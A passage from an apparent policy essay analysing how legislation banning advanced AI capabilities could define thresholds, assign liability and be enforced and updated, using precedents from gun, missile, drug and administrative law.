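The summary by Sanders and Casar covers any AI system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" the banned capabilities. Executive Order 14110 used nearly the same phrase, and also counted models whose developers had added safeguards against dangerous uses. A ban would achieve little if a company could sell a system that was one trivial change away from being illegal. But neither text defined "easily", and almost every change that Davidson and colleagues surveyed would count as easy if judged by cost alone.

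American gun law has a similar phrase. The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers weapons that use an explosive to fire a projectile and weapons that "may readily be converted" to do so. In 2022 the federal firearms agency issued a rule that applied the act to some kits for assembling guns at home. The Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). One kit, sold as "Buy Build Shoot", contained all the components of a pistol, and a person who had never seen it made a working gun from it in 21 minutes with common tools.

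The Court did not have to decide the limit of "readily", because the challengers had attacked the whole rule and at least some kits were clearly covered. Lower courts had considered that limit in cases about broken machine guns, which the law covers if somebody can readily restore them. In 1973 an appeals court held that the law covered a gun that needed about eight hours' work in a properly equipped machine shop. In 1980 a trial court excluded guns that needed a master gunsmith and $65,000 worth of equipment. The agency's 2022 rule lists the factors in such decisions, including time, skill, equipment, expense and whether the parts are easy to get.

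By those standards, the model that passes 84 projects is probably easy to modify, because the scaffold and the second model are both on open sale and a competent programmer could join them in a few days. But the first developer supplied only one of the three parts, whereas the kit's maker supplied all of them and advertised the result. A model can also become easier to modify without changing. Someone may spend a year finding a scaffold that adds 31 projects, but once they publish it, everyone else can install it in an afternoon. A model that was hard to modify could therefore become illegal within a day, and its developer could not have known this at the time of release.

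The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement between 35 countries on missile exports, takes a more exact approach. Its strictest controls cover rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. A rocket flies farther with a lighter warhead, so a manufacturer could otherwise avoid these controls by quoting its range with a heavy one. In the 1980s, Iraq roughly doubled the range of its Soviet Scud missiles, to about 650 km, by halving their warheads and enlarging their fuel tanks. Governments applying the regime therefore consider how far a buyer could trade payload for range. They also calculate range with full tanks and the best trajectory, and ignore limits imposed by data links or operating restrictions.

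An AI system has a similar trade-off between cost and ability. A system might pass 110 projects when it spends $50 on each and 125 when it spends $150. Both amounts are below the index's median fee of $200, so the regulator should judge the system at 125, whatever the default setting. A developer that caps customers' spending at $50 per project can lift the cap at any time, so the regulator should ignore the cap when judging the developer. The regulator could take the cap into account when judging a customer who cannot remove it.

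The missile regime applies these calculations to one missile at a time. Two rockets that each carry 250 kg don't become a controlled system just because a buyer could fire both. That is a precedent for leaving other developers' models out when testing a single model.

In the sample clause, the best replacement for "easily" is probably a fixed allowance of staff, time, money and software for the regulator's testers. The 21-minute figure also came from a practical trial, in which somebody built the gun. For example, five engineers might have 30 days, $100,000 and any software on public sale to improve a model before the official test. Those figures are placeholders. Whatever the allowance, a developer could give its own staff the same one before a release and see how much they improve the model.

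### Sharing responsibility

Holding only the first developer responsible would be simple to enforce, because there are few such companies, they have money and expertise, and those that host their models can see how customers use them and cut off access. But a developer that could go to prison over a scaffold someone else built would probably stop letting outsiders build them. The selector example also has three first developers, none of whom did anything unusual.

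Holding only the last integrator responsible puts liability on whoever completed the combination that crossed the limit. But that integrator may be a design studio with five employees that doesn't know how many of the 240 projects its software would pass. Larger companies could exploit this rule by selling a system that passes 119 projects and leaving a partner to offer a free add-on that lets it pass ten more, which would make the customer who installed the add-on criminally liable.

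The American and British bills spread responsibility more widely. The American one would cover people who possess or fund a banned system as well as those who build it, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes that its criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations. This approach has some political support. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse the models.

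In ControlAI's draft, section 7 makes it an offence to facilitate the development of a superintelligent system, intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk. Section 22 adds that an individual who is partly responsible for another person's offence, or who takes part in activities that contribute to it, is treated as having committed it. To use the defence available, the individual must prove three things: that they did not intend to take part, that they could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and that they took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer at the scaffold company who neither knew nor could have known what a customer was doing would still have no defence without proving the third. Since the engineer could face life imprisonment, proof of the first two should be enough.

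The draft does distinguish between contributors at sentencing, when a court must consider each offender's role, seniority and control over the activities. Its rules on property are harsher. After a conviction, the court must order the forfeiture of model weights, software and equipment relevant to the offence, and must then normally order their destruction. The section is not limited to things the offender owns. Under a similar provision in the sample clause, the first developer could, on a literal reading, lose a model that was lawful by itself because the customer was convicted.

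The draft is least clear about combinations of systems. Its test of independence covers only the involvement of people, so a system that depends on a rival's model could still have a skill "independently". The main definition does not settle whether several systems working together count as one. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes an almost identical definition from the bill introduced in September. ControlAI had thought of the problem, since the draft requires the minister's annual report to cover the "aggregation or coalescence of capabilities", but this is only a duty to report.

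Civil law handles shared responsibility more easily. According to Out-Law, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, found that English private law can make businesses liable for unintended harm from AI. Employers may be liable for how their staff use it, for example. A civil court can also divide the compensation, so that the scaffold company pays more than the customer. A criminal court can give shorter sentences to lesser offenders, but it still has to decide whether each is guilty.

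For the sample clause, a reasonable compromise is to make whoever assembles the system responsible from the start, and its suppliers responsible once they know. A formal notice from the regulator can establish that knowledge, which spares a court much of the argument about what a company's staff had realised:

> An "AI system" means everything that works on a project without meaningful human direction, including all the models, copies and software involved. Whoever combines the parts counts as the system's builder. If the regulator notifies a supplier that customers are using its product in a banned system, the supplier must take reasonable steps to stop them.

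In the first example, the customer would have built the banned system. The scaffold company and both developers would have to act after a notice, perhaps by blocking that combination or closing the account. The first developer's model would also score 115 in the official test, so the developer could not release a more capable version until the regulator had tested it on 1,000 new projects. In the second example, the selector's author would be responsible, and a notice to all three developers would prevent each from shifting responsibility to the other two.

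### Models that anyone can download

These remedies depend on suppliers being able to stop supplying. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anybody can then copy a model, change it and run it on their own computers. The developer cannot see what people do with it, enforce a spending cap or take it back. Safeguards also offer little protection. In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's public models for less than $200.

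A developer that publishes weights therefore has to get the decision right on the day of release, including an allowance for scaffolds that nobody has written yet. Davidson and colleagues recommended a "safety buffer", in effect a guard band for such improvements. Suppose later scaffolds typically add 31 projects, as in the first example. The guard band for measurement error starts at 107, so the limit for publishing weights would be:

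> 107 − 31 = 76 projects

The model that passes 84 could then be sold as a hosted service, but its developer could not publish the weights. To choose a real figure, the regulator could measure how much the scores of earlier public models rose in the year or two after release.

A lower limit would hurt researchers, who use public models to study how AI works, and small companies, which use them to avoid depending on a few large suppliers. Those suppliers would benefit from a rule that stopped others from giving away competing products. Such a rule is easier to justify in a ban on helping to build biological weapons than in one meant to prevent job losses, because a single misuse could kill many people and nobody could recall the copies.

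The original ban would still apply to people who turn a public model into a system that passes 120 projects. There could be thousands of such people, so the regulator would do better to act against anyone who publishes a ready-made combination. In the United States, acting against publishers would raise a free-speech objection, because a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

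The exemption for older systems protects those "on public sale on 1 January 2027", which a court might not apply to a model that was free to download. The exemption should instead say "publicly available", which would cover both free and paid systems.

A national law also has little effect on weights that a foreign company publishes. Under ControlAI's draft, a developer abroad commits no offence unless a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom or the developer directs or materially influences work there. A British customer who downloaded a foreign model and assembled a banned system from it might be the only person involved whom a British court could try.

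## Writing a rule that a court can apply

That customer could go to prison for combining a downloaded model with someone else's software. Before convicting, a court would ask whether the customer could have understood what the law forbade, and whether they knew what the combined system could do. The sample clause addresses the first question fairly well but doesn't address the second.

### What criminal law requires of a definition

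American courts can strike down a criminal law that ordinary people cannot understand, or that lets police and prosecutors decide what it means. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that gave longer sentences to people with earlier convictions for crimes posing a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime, guess how dangerous it was, and then decide how much danger was enough. The Court did not object to asking a jury whether a defendant's actual conduct created a substantial risk.

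The phrase "could lead to" in the American superintelligence bill requires a similar guess about how a whole technology will develop. The bill's list of six traits would solve this problem only if it is complete rather than a set of examples. British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, but they can declare that it breaches the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires criminal laws to be clear enough for people to foresee what conduct is a crime.

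Courts in both countries also resolve serious doubt about a criminal law's meaning in favour of the accused. Vague drafting can therefore make a ban narrower than lawmakers intended. A judge who could not decide whether Fable 5.2's 99 professional jobs were "a broad range of tasks" would have to acquit.

Prosecutors must usually prove a guilty state of mind as well. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), police found a rifle altered to fire automatically, which legally made it a machine gun. Its owner said it had never fired automatically for him. The Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had to prove he knew of the features that made the rifle a machine gun, although the statute did not mention knowledge. An American court would probably read the sample clause the same way, so prosecutors would have to prove that the customer knew the system could complete 120 projects, which a small design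 studio could not have known without running the official set.

### When the developer cannot know in advance

The studio's problem is harder for a developer. If Anthropic trained a successor to Fable 5.2 and found that it passed 125 projects, the company would already have built a banned system.

One answer is strict liability, which punishes the developer regardless of what it knew. Katalina Hernandez calls this essential in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, citing product liability and American export controls as precedents. Both precedents are weaker than they look. Product liability mostly leads to compensation rather than punishment. An American exporter can face a civil penalty without fault, but prison requires a wilful violation. Strict liability would also give a developer that discovered a banned ability by accident a strong reason to keep quiet about it.

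American hemp farmers faced the same uncertainty. Under the Department of Agriculture's 2021 rules, a crop with more than 0.3% THC, the intoxicating compound in cannabis, did not count as legal hemp. THC levels depend partly on weather and harvest time, so even a careful farmer could grow an illegal crop. The farmer had to destroy or treat the crop, but did not commit even a negligent violation if they had made reasonable efforts to grow legal hemp and the crop tested at 1% or less. A ban on an AI capability could require a developer to switch off a system without making the developer criminally liable.

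Recklessness is a middle standard between punishing every accident and punishing only certain knowledge. In American law, it usually means being aware of a serious risk and unjustifiably taking it. Past results matter under this standard because they can show that a developer was aware of the risk. Fable gained 56 projects in one release, and Fable 5.2 needs 21 more to reach the limit. A developer that knows this and trains a much larger successor can't plausibly claim to be surprised by a score of 125.

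### The British offences step by step

Section 7 of ControlAI's draft contains an intentional offence and a reckless one. The intentional offence covers activities "designed to" develop a superintelligent system or make its development easier. These include any activity designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill. Somebody who deliberately trains a model to break into computers therefore falls under this offence, even if they have never thought about superintelligence. They cannot defend themselves by showing that they followed an industry code or that the work was a sideline to other research.

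The reckless offence has more steps. Suppose a company trains a model to write better software, and the model's success rate at breaking into test networks unexpectedly rises from 40% to 60%.

1. The intentional offence does not apply, because nobody designed the training to improve hacking.
2. If an expert would call the rise a meaningful increase, the court presumes that the company's work created a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or making its development easier. Prosecutors need not show that the model was anywhere near superintelligence.
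3. Prosecutors must then show that the company failed to consider the risk properly, or went ahead when a reasonable developer with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have. If the company broke the minister's rules on precautions in a way connected with the risk, that is enough unless there is evidence to the contrary.
4. The court must also consider whether the company could have foreseen the risk, whether it ignored warnings or test results, and what extra precautions it took. Precautions meant to contain a superintelligent system, instead of preventing one, do not count in its favour.

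The presumption in step 2 relies on hindsight, since a result that surprised everyone becomes proof that the risk existed beforehand. ControlAI let the accused rebut the presumption in step 3 with contrary evidence but did not say the same for step 2, so a court might well treat the step 2 presumption as final. American courts do not allow presumptions that force a jury to find part of a crime proved. European human rights law allows them within reasonable limits, but a presumption that could lead to a life sentence might exceed those limits.

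Under step 3 of the draft, a person can also be reckless for failing to think about a risk, a standard that English law has abandoned. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop and caused about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that they were not reckless unless they had been aware of the risk.

People who only contribute to somebody else's offence are in a worse position, because section 22 makes them prove their own innocent state of mind. In *R v Lambert* (2001), a cocaine possession case, the House of Lords said that under a similar provision the accused should only have to offer some evidence of an innocent state of mind, and prosecutors should then have to disprove it. ControlAI could write that rule into section 22.

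The draft protects developers that report accidents, provided they took the precautions the minister prescribes. But the minister has six months after the bill becomes law to set up the scheme, while the offences take effect after three. For up to three months, a developer that reported an accident could be confessing to a crime that carries a life sentence. Section 20 also contains an obvious mistake. It sets the fine for breaking the precaution rules by referring to an offence "under section 13(7)", but 13(7) requires the minister to review the evidence, and the offence is in 13(9). Judges can correct such mistakes, but they are reluctant to do so to a defendant's disadvantage.

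Parliament may never have to fix these problems. According to Out-Law, private members' bills very rarely become law. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government will not support this one but is exploring narrower measures on national security.

### American penalties, and the complaint about ordinary research

The American penalties are also severe. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Bernie Sanders's Senate office lists up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty" for companies, which normally means that the state dissolves the company. These penalties cover anyone who attempts to violate or "circumvent" the prohibitions. Lawyers would argue about whether a company that stops at 119 projects is complying with a ban or circumventing it. If stopping there counts as circumvention,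 the ban no longer has a clear threshold.

In Reason's interpretation, the penalties also cover reckless possession of a system with just one precursor trait, which could affect a great many people. To be liable, a business that keeps a chatbot on its own server would only have to be aware of a serious risk that the chatbot can deceive people. The sponsors have told the public that current models can hack into computers, which makes it harder for anyone to plead ignorance.

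Critics can fairly say that such rules would punish ordinary research. Supporters reply that a recklessness standard protects careful people and that the companies have been warned repeatedly. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced the British bill, wrote in PoliticsHome that companies are "recklessly racing" despite warnings from scientists and their own chief executives. Sanders also relied on the companies' admissions when he announced his bill, according to Axios.

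That reply works for some defendants. A developer that ignores its own test results has received a specific warning, and a jury can fairly hold it responsible. But an engineer can't learn from a general statement that AI might cause extinction whether next month's model will be better at hacking. If general warnings were enough to prove recklessness, everyone in the industry would be reckless. The reply also does not apply to the British intentional offence, which requires no warning. Section 14 of the draft also makes it a crime to work on having AI carry out AI research largely by itself, again with a possible life sentence, and the leading companies do this work openly.

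A recklessness standard can also protect developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would free the developer of a frontier model from liability for critical harms if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety protocol and a transparency report. How much "recklessly" covers depends on which warnings count, so a drafter can list them, for example an internal test result above 107 projects or a notice from the regulator.

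### Bump stocks: the cost of defining by mechanism

A drafter who finds a performance test too uncertain may prefer to define the banned thing by how it works. American machine-gun law shows the drawback. The National Firearms Act of 1934 covers any weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". An ordinary semi-automatic rifle fires one shot for each pull of the trigger, so it is not a machine gun.

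A bump stock is an accessory that replaces the part of a rifle held against the shoulder. After each shot, the recoil slides the gun back, and the shooter's steady forward push brings the trigger against a stationary finger again, firing the next shot. This repeats as long as the shooter keeps pushing. Justice Sonia Sotomayor put the rate at 400 to 800 rounds a minute, which overlaps with that of military rifles. A gunman used bump stocks to kill dozens of people at a concert in Las Vegas in October 2017.

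The federal firearms agency had told manufacturers for years that most bump stocks were lawful. In 2018 it reclassified them as machine guns and ordered owners to destroy them or hand them in. The Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, complains that this change of interpretation made criminals of millions of Americans. The agency estimated that there were no more than about 520,000 of the devices, but the complaint about fair notice is sound at either number. Michael Cargill, a gun-shop owner in Texas, handed in two and sued.

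Cargill won by six votes to three in the US Supreme Court's *Garland v. Cargill* (2024). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that the trigger has to reset and move again before every shot, so each shot is a separate function of the trigger. The bump stock only shortens the interval between shots. A skilled shooter can also bump-fire a rifle without a bump stock, and the majority pointed out that on the agency's reasoning this too would be firing several shots by a single function of the trigger, which the agency did not accept. The majority added that the gun does not fire "automatically", because the shooter has to keep pushing it forward. Justice Sotomayor dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to ban exactly this kind of weapon. Welty, in *Supreme Court*, a note from the University of North Carolina, points out that this was not a criminal case. But the same definition decides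 who goes to prison, so the Court could not read it more broadly for a civil rule.

The legislators of 1934 presumably cared about how fast a gun could kill people. They described the only mechanism they knew for firing that fast, and 90 years later a different mechanism fell outside their definition. An AI law that banned a particular training method would risk the same result. A rule based on performance has a different problem, because a gun's rate of fire depends partly on the shooter. In 2018 Florida banned accessories that raise the rate above what a person could achieve without them. That wording covers any future mechanism, but a Florida court may have to decide which person the law means, as a court would if an AI law referred to "human cognitive performance".

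### Legal highs: proving an effect

Britain's older drug law listed banned substances, and chemists kept inventing unlisted ones, which shops sold as "legal highs". The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 instead made it a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, to produce or supply almost any substance capable of affecting a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Legislators set no minimum strength, so the definition would have covered coffee and beer. They had to exempt caffeine, alcohol, tobacco, food and medicines.

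The British government's scientific advisers warned in 2015 that nobody could prove beyond question that a substance was psychoactive without giving it to people. Irish police had already struggled with a similar 2010 law, which produced only a handful of prosecutions in its first five years. British prosecutors use a proxy. Forensic scientists test whether a substance acts on the same brain receptors as known drugs, and an expert tells the court what that implies about its effect on people.

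Most of the disputes concerned a few familiar products. Poppers, which people inhale for a brief rush, widen blood vessels. The advisers concluded in 2016 that the law did not cover them because they affect the brain only indirectly. In 2018 the Court of Appeal decided in a case about nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, that an indirect effect is enough, which made the legal status of poppers uncertain again. At least two laughing-gas trials had collapsed in 2017 over whether the gas was an exempt medicine, and the Court of Appeal ruled later that year that canisters sold for parties were not medicines. In 2023 the government moved nitrous oxide to the older list of named drugs, so prosecutors now need to prove only what the substance is.

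The Home Office's review of the act, published in November 2018, was fairly positive. Shops had largely stopped selling the drugs openly, and use had fallen in the general population. Among people aged 16 to 24, surveyed use fell from 2.6% in the year before the act to 1.2% in the year it took effect. But sales had moved to street dealers, and use of synthetic cannabis remained high among homeless people and prisoners. The review could not separate the effect of the act from other changes, such as a ban on many synthetic cannabis products by name in December 2016.

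This is moderately good news for capability bans. Most shopkeepers gave up without a trial because they knew what they were selling and did not want to pay for experts. AI developers have far more money at stake and would contest every doubtful case. However, the sample clause can be tested directly, because a regulator can run an AI system on the 240 projects, whereas giving an unknown powder to volunteers would be unethical. The British definition of superintelligence can't be tested directly either, because testers can only infer what a system would do to a government.

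### Who decides that a system crossed the threshold

In an American criminal trial, a jury must find every part of the offence proved beyond reasonable doubt, which raises the practical threshold. A system exactly at the limit would, by chance, score 133 or more about one time in twenty and 138 or more about one time in a hundred. The regulator would start to act at 107, but a prosecutor relying on one test might want a score of nearly 140.

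The evidence would also be difficult to present in court. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that laboratory analysts who had certified a substance as cocaine had to appear for cross-examination. Defence lawyers would demand to cross-examine the evaluators who judged the 240 projects, and would want to see the projects, which the regulator needs to keep secret. The regulator could retire each set of projects after using it in a trial.

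An agency could decide faster and with more expertise, but its finding could not replace the jury's in an American prosecution. Legislators can avoid this problem by making it an offence to disobey an official order. Under ControlAI's draft, anyone who ignores an emergency direction without a reasonable excuse faces up to two years in prison. The court would mainly have to decide whether the minister issued the direction and whether the accused obeyed it.

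A panel of outside experts would be more independent than an agency, and the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI has used this method. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is close to some definitions of superintelligence. Microsoft, which began investing in OpenAI in 2019, had a licence that did not cover AGI, and at first OpenAI's board had the right to decide when the company had reached it. The board therefore had a commercial reason to declare AGI early, while a developer under a ban would have a reason to deny for as long as possible that its system had reached the banned capability.

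The companies changed the arrangement repeatedly. The Information reported in December 2024 that they had agreed in 2023 to define AGI as systems able to earn about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 they announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Some of Microsoft's rights, including its share of OpenAI's revenue, would last until the panel did so. In April 2026 they dropped that condition. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030 regardless of its technological progress, subject to a cap, and Microsoft's licence to its models lasts until 2032. OpenAI's president said in September that Astra might qualify as AGI, but by then this no longer affected the payments.

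No panel is known to have ruled on the question, so the contract doesn't show how well experts would decide it. The companies may also have had purely commercial reasons for the change. Still, two rich companies with good lawyers tried a board's judgement, a profit figure and a panel before settling on dates. Their panel would have had to apply the charter's phrase about "most economically valuable work", whereas a panel under the sample clause would only have to compare a test result with 120.

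Its finding could then work in the way the list of named drugs does, by sparing the court the scientific argument:

> A person commits an offence if they build or run a system knowing that it can complete 120 projects, or consciously ignoring a serious risk that it can. A developer that discovers after training that its system can do this commits no offence if it tells the regulator within three days and keeps the system switched off until the regulator decides what to do with it. If an independent panel finds that a system can complete 120 projects, anyone who has notice of the finding and keeps running the system commits an offence.

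The customer with the downloaded model could not be prosecuted until a notice arrived, unless they already knew what they had built. They would need a quick way to appeal the panel's finding, because the court trying them could not reopen it. Ignoring a notice should carry a much shorter sentence than knowingly building a banned system, since the prosecutor has less to prove.

### Requiring a licence before training

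Legislators could avoid more of the proof problem by requiring a licence before training. The American bill includes one. Stan reports that after the pause ends, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the new department.

| What the prosecutor must prove | Ban on the capability | Training without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | The system can complete 120 projects | The training run used more than 10^25 operations, and the developer had no licence |
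| Main evidence | Test results and evaluators' testimony | Chip records, cloud bills and the regulator's register |
| State of mind | The developer knew of the ability or ignored a serious risk of it | The developer knew roughly how large the run was |
| Harmless systems affected | Few, if the test is good | Every unlicensed run above the line |

The regulator can also attach conditions to a licence, such as a duty to stop and report when a model passes 107 projects. A prosecutor would then need only the company's test log and proof that the company did not report.

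Licensing changes who bears the consequences when a model is more capable than expected, but it does not show in advance what the model will be able to do. A regulator deciding whether to license Fable 5.2 would have seen that Fable 5.1 passed 43 projects, and would probably have approved the run. Fable 5.2 passed 99, which would have surprised the regulator as well as the company. If the statute includes protection from prosecution, a developer that kept to its licence and ended up with a model that passed 125 would lose the model but not face trial. Under the American bill, a company with a charter might still be guilty of a crime if its system showed a precursor trait.

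Licensing would burden everyone who trains a large model, even a harmless one. American drug regulators aim to decide on an ordinary new medicine in about ten months. If the length of task that leading models can complete doubled every 3.5 months, it would grow about sevenfold during a review that long. Large companies can pay lawyers and wait out the delay, so licensing would also protect them from smaller rivals. Officials would probably be too cautious, because the public blames them for a disaster they allowed and rarely notices a useful system they refused. The capability ban would also have to stay in force to cover efficient models below the compute line.

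For a clause about lost jobs, the existing duty to notify the regulator and submit the finished system for testing is enough. A training licence is justified if the danger could begin during training, as the sponsors of both superintelligence bills believe. Training without a licence should then carry a fine or a short prison sentence, because proving the size of a training run does not prove that anyone was in danger.

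## Changing the threshold over time, and who may do it

The numbers in a law will go out of date whether it relies on a licence, a ban or both. The sample clause's limit of 120 projects refers to freelance jobs that people had done by 2025. The regulator will have to replace those projects as they leak, and each new set can change what a score of 120 means.

### Fixed, dated and relative thresholds

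A fixed threshold is a number in the statute, such as 120 projects. A dated threshold compares new systems with those that existed on a particular date. The May 2024 version of SB 1047, for example, compared new models with those of 2024. A relative threshold compares them with the best current systems. The EU's AI Act uses one for "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

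Suppose three countries adopt the sample clause in January 2027, when the best system on sale passes 99 projects. The first bans any system that passes at least 120. The second bans any system that passes at least 21 more than the best one on sale on 1 January 2027. The third bans any system that passes at least 21 more than the best one currently on sale. All three limits start at 120. Developers release a new system every six months, each as capable as the law allows. In January 2028 each regulator replaces the leaked projects, and the new ones are harder, so every system passes 15 fewer.

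| Date | Highest lawful score, fixed | Highest lawful score, dated | Highest lawful score, relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | 119 | 119 | 119 |
| January 2028 | 134 | 119 | 139 |
| July 2028 | 134 | 119 | 159 |
| January 2029 | 134 | 119 | 179 |

The table converts all scores to the original set of projects. Under the relative threshold, each release is lawful because the previous one was, and after two years companies can sell systems that do three-quarters of the work, though the law was meant to stop them at half. The fixed threshold also in effect rises, to 56%, although its wording hasn't changed. The dated threshold holds because the regulator can run Fable 5.2 on the new projects, find that it passes 84 instead of 99, and move the limit to 105.

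For this to work, the regulator has to keep a copy of the reference system and run it with software from January 2027, because a later scaffold would raise its score and therefore the legal limit. The regulator should also make the comparison on far more than 240 projects to reduce chance error.

New projects are likely to be harder because they come from work that clients still pay people to do. If clients stop hiring illustrators because AI draws well enough, a fresh sample will contain few illustrations and more of the work that AI fails at. Scores would then fall because AI had taken the jobs. The statute should therefore also fix the mix of work at its 2025 proportions.

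The European wording would fail differently as a ban. If the law prohibited every system that matches the most advanced one, the most advanced system would always be illegal, and once it was removed, the next best would become illegal. Based on published scores, the ban would remove Fable 5.2 first, then GPT-6 Astra, then Fable 5.1.

A relative threshold makes much more sense as a trigger for extra duties than for a ban. Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that American officials chose 10^26 training operations in 2023, when no model had reached that figure. Grok 3 was the first to reach it, in February 2025. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator with a small staff would rather examine the ten most capable. But a model that could help to build a biological weapon in 2026 will be just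 as dangerous in 2028, even if better models have pushed it out of the top ten. And if 200 systems can each do half of all remote work, that is a reason to enforce the sample clause rather than relax it.

### Who may change it in the United States

Congress can amend its own statute but rarely does so quickly. Agencies can usually move faster. An agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, answers them, publishes the final rule and waits another 30 to 60 days. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, this takes several months to several years, and White House review of important rules typically adds several months. By comparison, the best score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between the middle of 2026 and November.

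An agency can skip some or all of these steps for "good cause", for instance when following them would be impracticable. The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the 30-day wait for its October 2023 chip rule. Congress can also shorten the procedure in the statute or set the agency a deadline.

A fast procedure is of little use if a court throws out the result. For 40 years, under *Chevron* deference, American judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and an agency's reading now wins only if it persuades the judge. In 2011, motor manufacturers lost a challenge to the Department of Energy's definition of small electric motors because the court found the statute unclear about motors between 1 and 3 horsepower and deferred to the department. The statute told the department to set efficiency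 standards and test requirements for small motors but never expressly told it to define them, so today a judge would probably compare the department's definition with the manufacturers' and pick the better one.

Numbers that officials set long ago can also be challenged in court. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a group that campaigns against regulation, reported in October 2026 that a federal appeals court had refused to defer to the Federal Reserve over its 2011 rule capping card fees at 21 cents. The company that sued did not exist when the rule came out, but it could sue because the Supreme Court had changed the time limit for such challenges. May (2026), in *Modern Administrative Law 2026 Supplement*, lists that change among the most significant developments of the past three years.

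A ban on AI should say expressly that the regulator may change the threshold, and that power has to be wide enough to keep the threshold useful. The final text of SB 1047 would have let a California agency reset the compute limit from 2027, but not the $100 million cost limit beside it. If training had become so cheap that the cost limit was useless, the agency could not have changed it.

Two other doctrines limit what Congress can delegate to agencies. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" to decide matters of great economic or political significance. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a statute that tells an agency to define advanced models by "technical conditions". The agency defines them by compute for ten years, then adds a capability test because someone finds a way to train powerful models cheaply. A sceptical court could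 find that Congress never clearly approved the change.

It is hard to predict how the Supreme Court would rule on such a case. In February 2026 it struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs. Hunton's *Special Analysis* counts seven separate opinions in that case, and the justices disagreed even about whether the major questions doctrine exists. According to *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine*, the dissenters thought the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs. That view would help defend export controls but not a domestic ban.

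The nondelegation doctrine forbids Congress to give away its lawmaking power altogether. In practice, a statute survives if it contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the Supreme Court has struck down only two laws on this ground, both in 1935. In 2025 it rejected another such challenge, to how the telecommunications regulator sets fees (The Regulatory Review, *The Supreme Court’s 2024-2025 Regulatory Term*, 2025). Some justices want a stricter rule, under which Congress would make all the policy decisions and agencies would only fill in details.

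Drug law is the closest precedent for a criminal ban. Congress allowed the Attorney General to ban a new drug for a year, after 30 days' notice, to avoid an imminent danger to the public. In *Touby v. United States* (1991) the Supreme Court unanimously upheld this power, even though people could go to prison over a substance that Congress had never considered. A regulator that could lower the AI threshold temporarily, for a stated reason and by a limited amount, would have a similar legal basis.

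### Who may change it in Europe and Britain

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission "shall" amend the thresholds and add benchmarks when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block a change within three months, a period they can extend to six. The Commission can also designate individual models without waiting for a new threshold.

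The Commission has not used its power to change the threshold. France and Germany pressed for a higher one to spare their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April it still had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had asked for one and tens of models were about to cross the threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), which calls the matter an early test of whether the Act can keep up. The threshold was still 10^25 on 27 July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 51*).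 The Act says the Commission "shall" change the threshold when necessary, but this has little effect because the Commission also decides whether a change is necessary.

ControlAI's British draft requires more approval from Parliament for more important changes. Only a new Act of Parliament could change the definition of superintelligence. A minister could add a precursor skill to the list if both Houses of Parliament voted for it. Ministers could also set the thresholds that count as evidence of a "material improvement" in a skill, through regulations that stand unless one of the Houses objects. The House of Commons last blocked a regulation that way in 1979, so in effect ministers would set those thresholds alone.

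The draft partly makes up for this by requiring the minister, at least every six months, to review the statement to Parliament that justifies the precautions and revise it if necessary. Unlike the European text, it requires someone to look at the evidence even when no one is complaining.

Section 6 of the draft also contains a cross-reference error. The section lets the minister add to the list of forbidden research goals, which carry a possible life sentence. It requires a vote of both Houses for "regulations under subsection (5)", but the power is in subsection (4). Read literally, the draft lets a minister create a crime punishable by life imprisonment under the weaker procedure.

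### Naming a system instead of publishing a number

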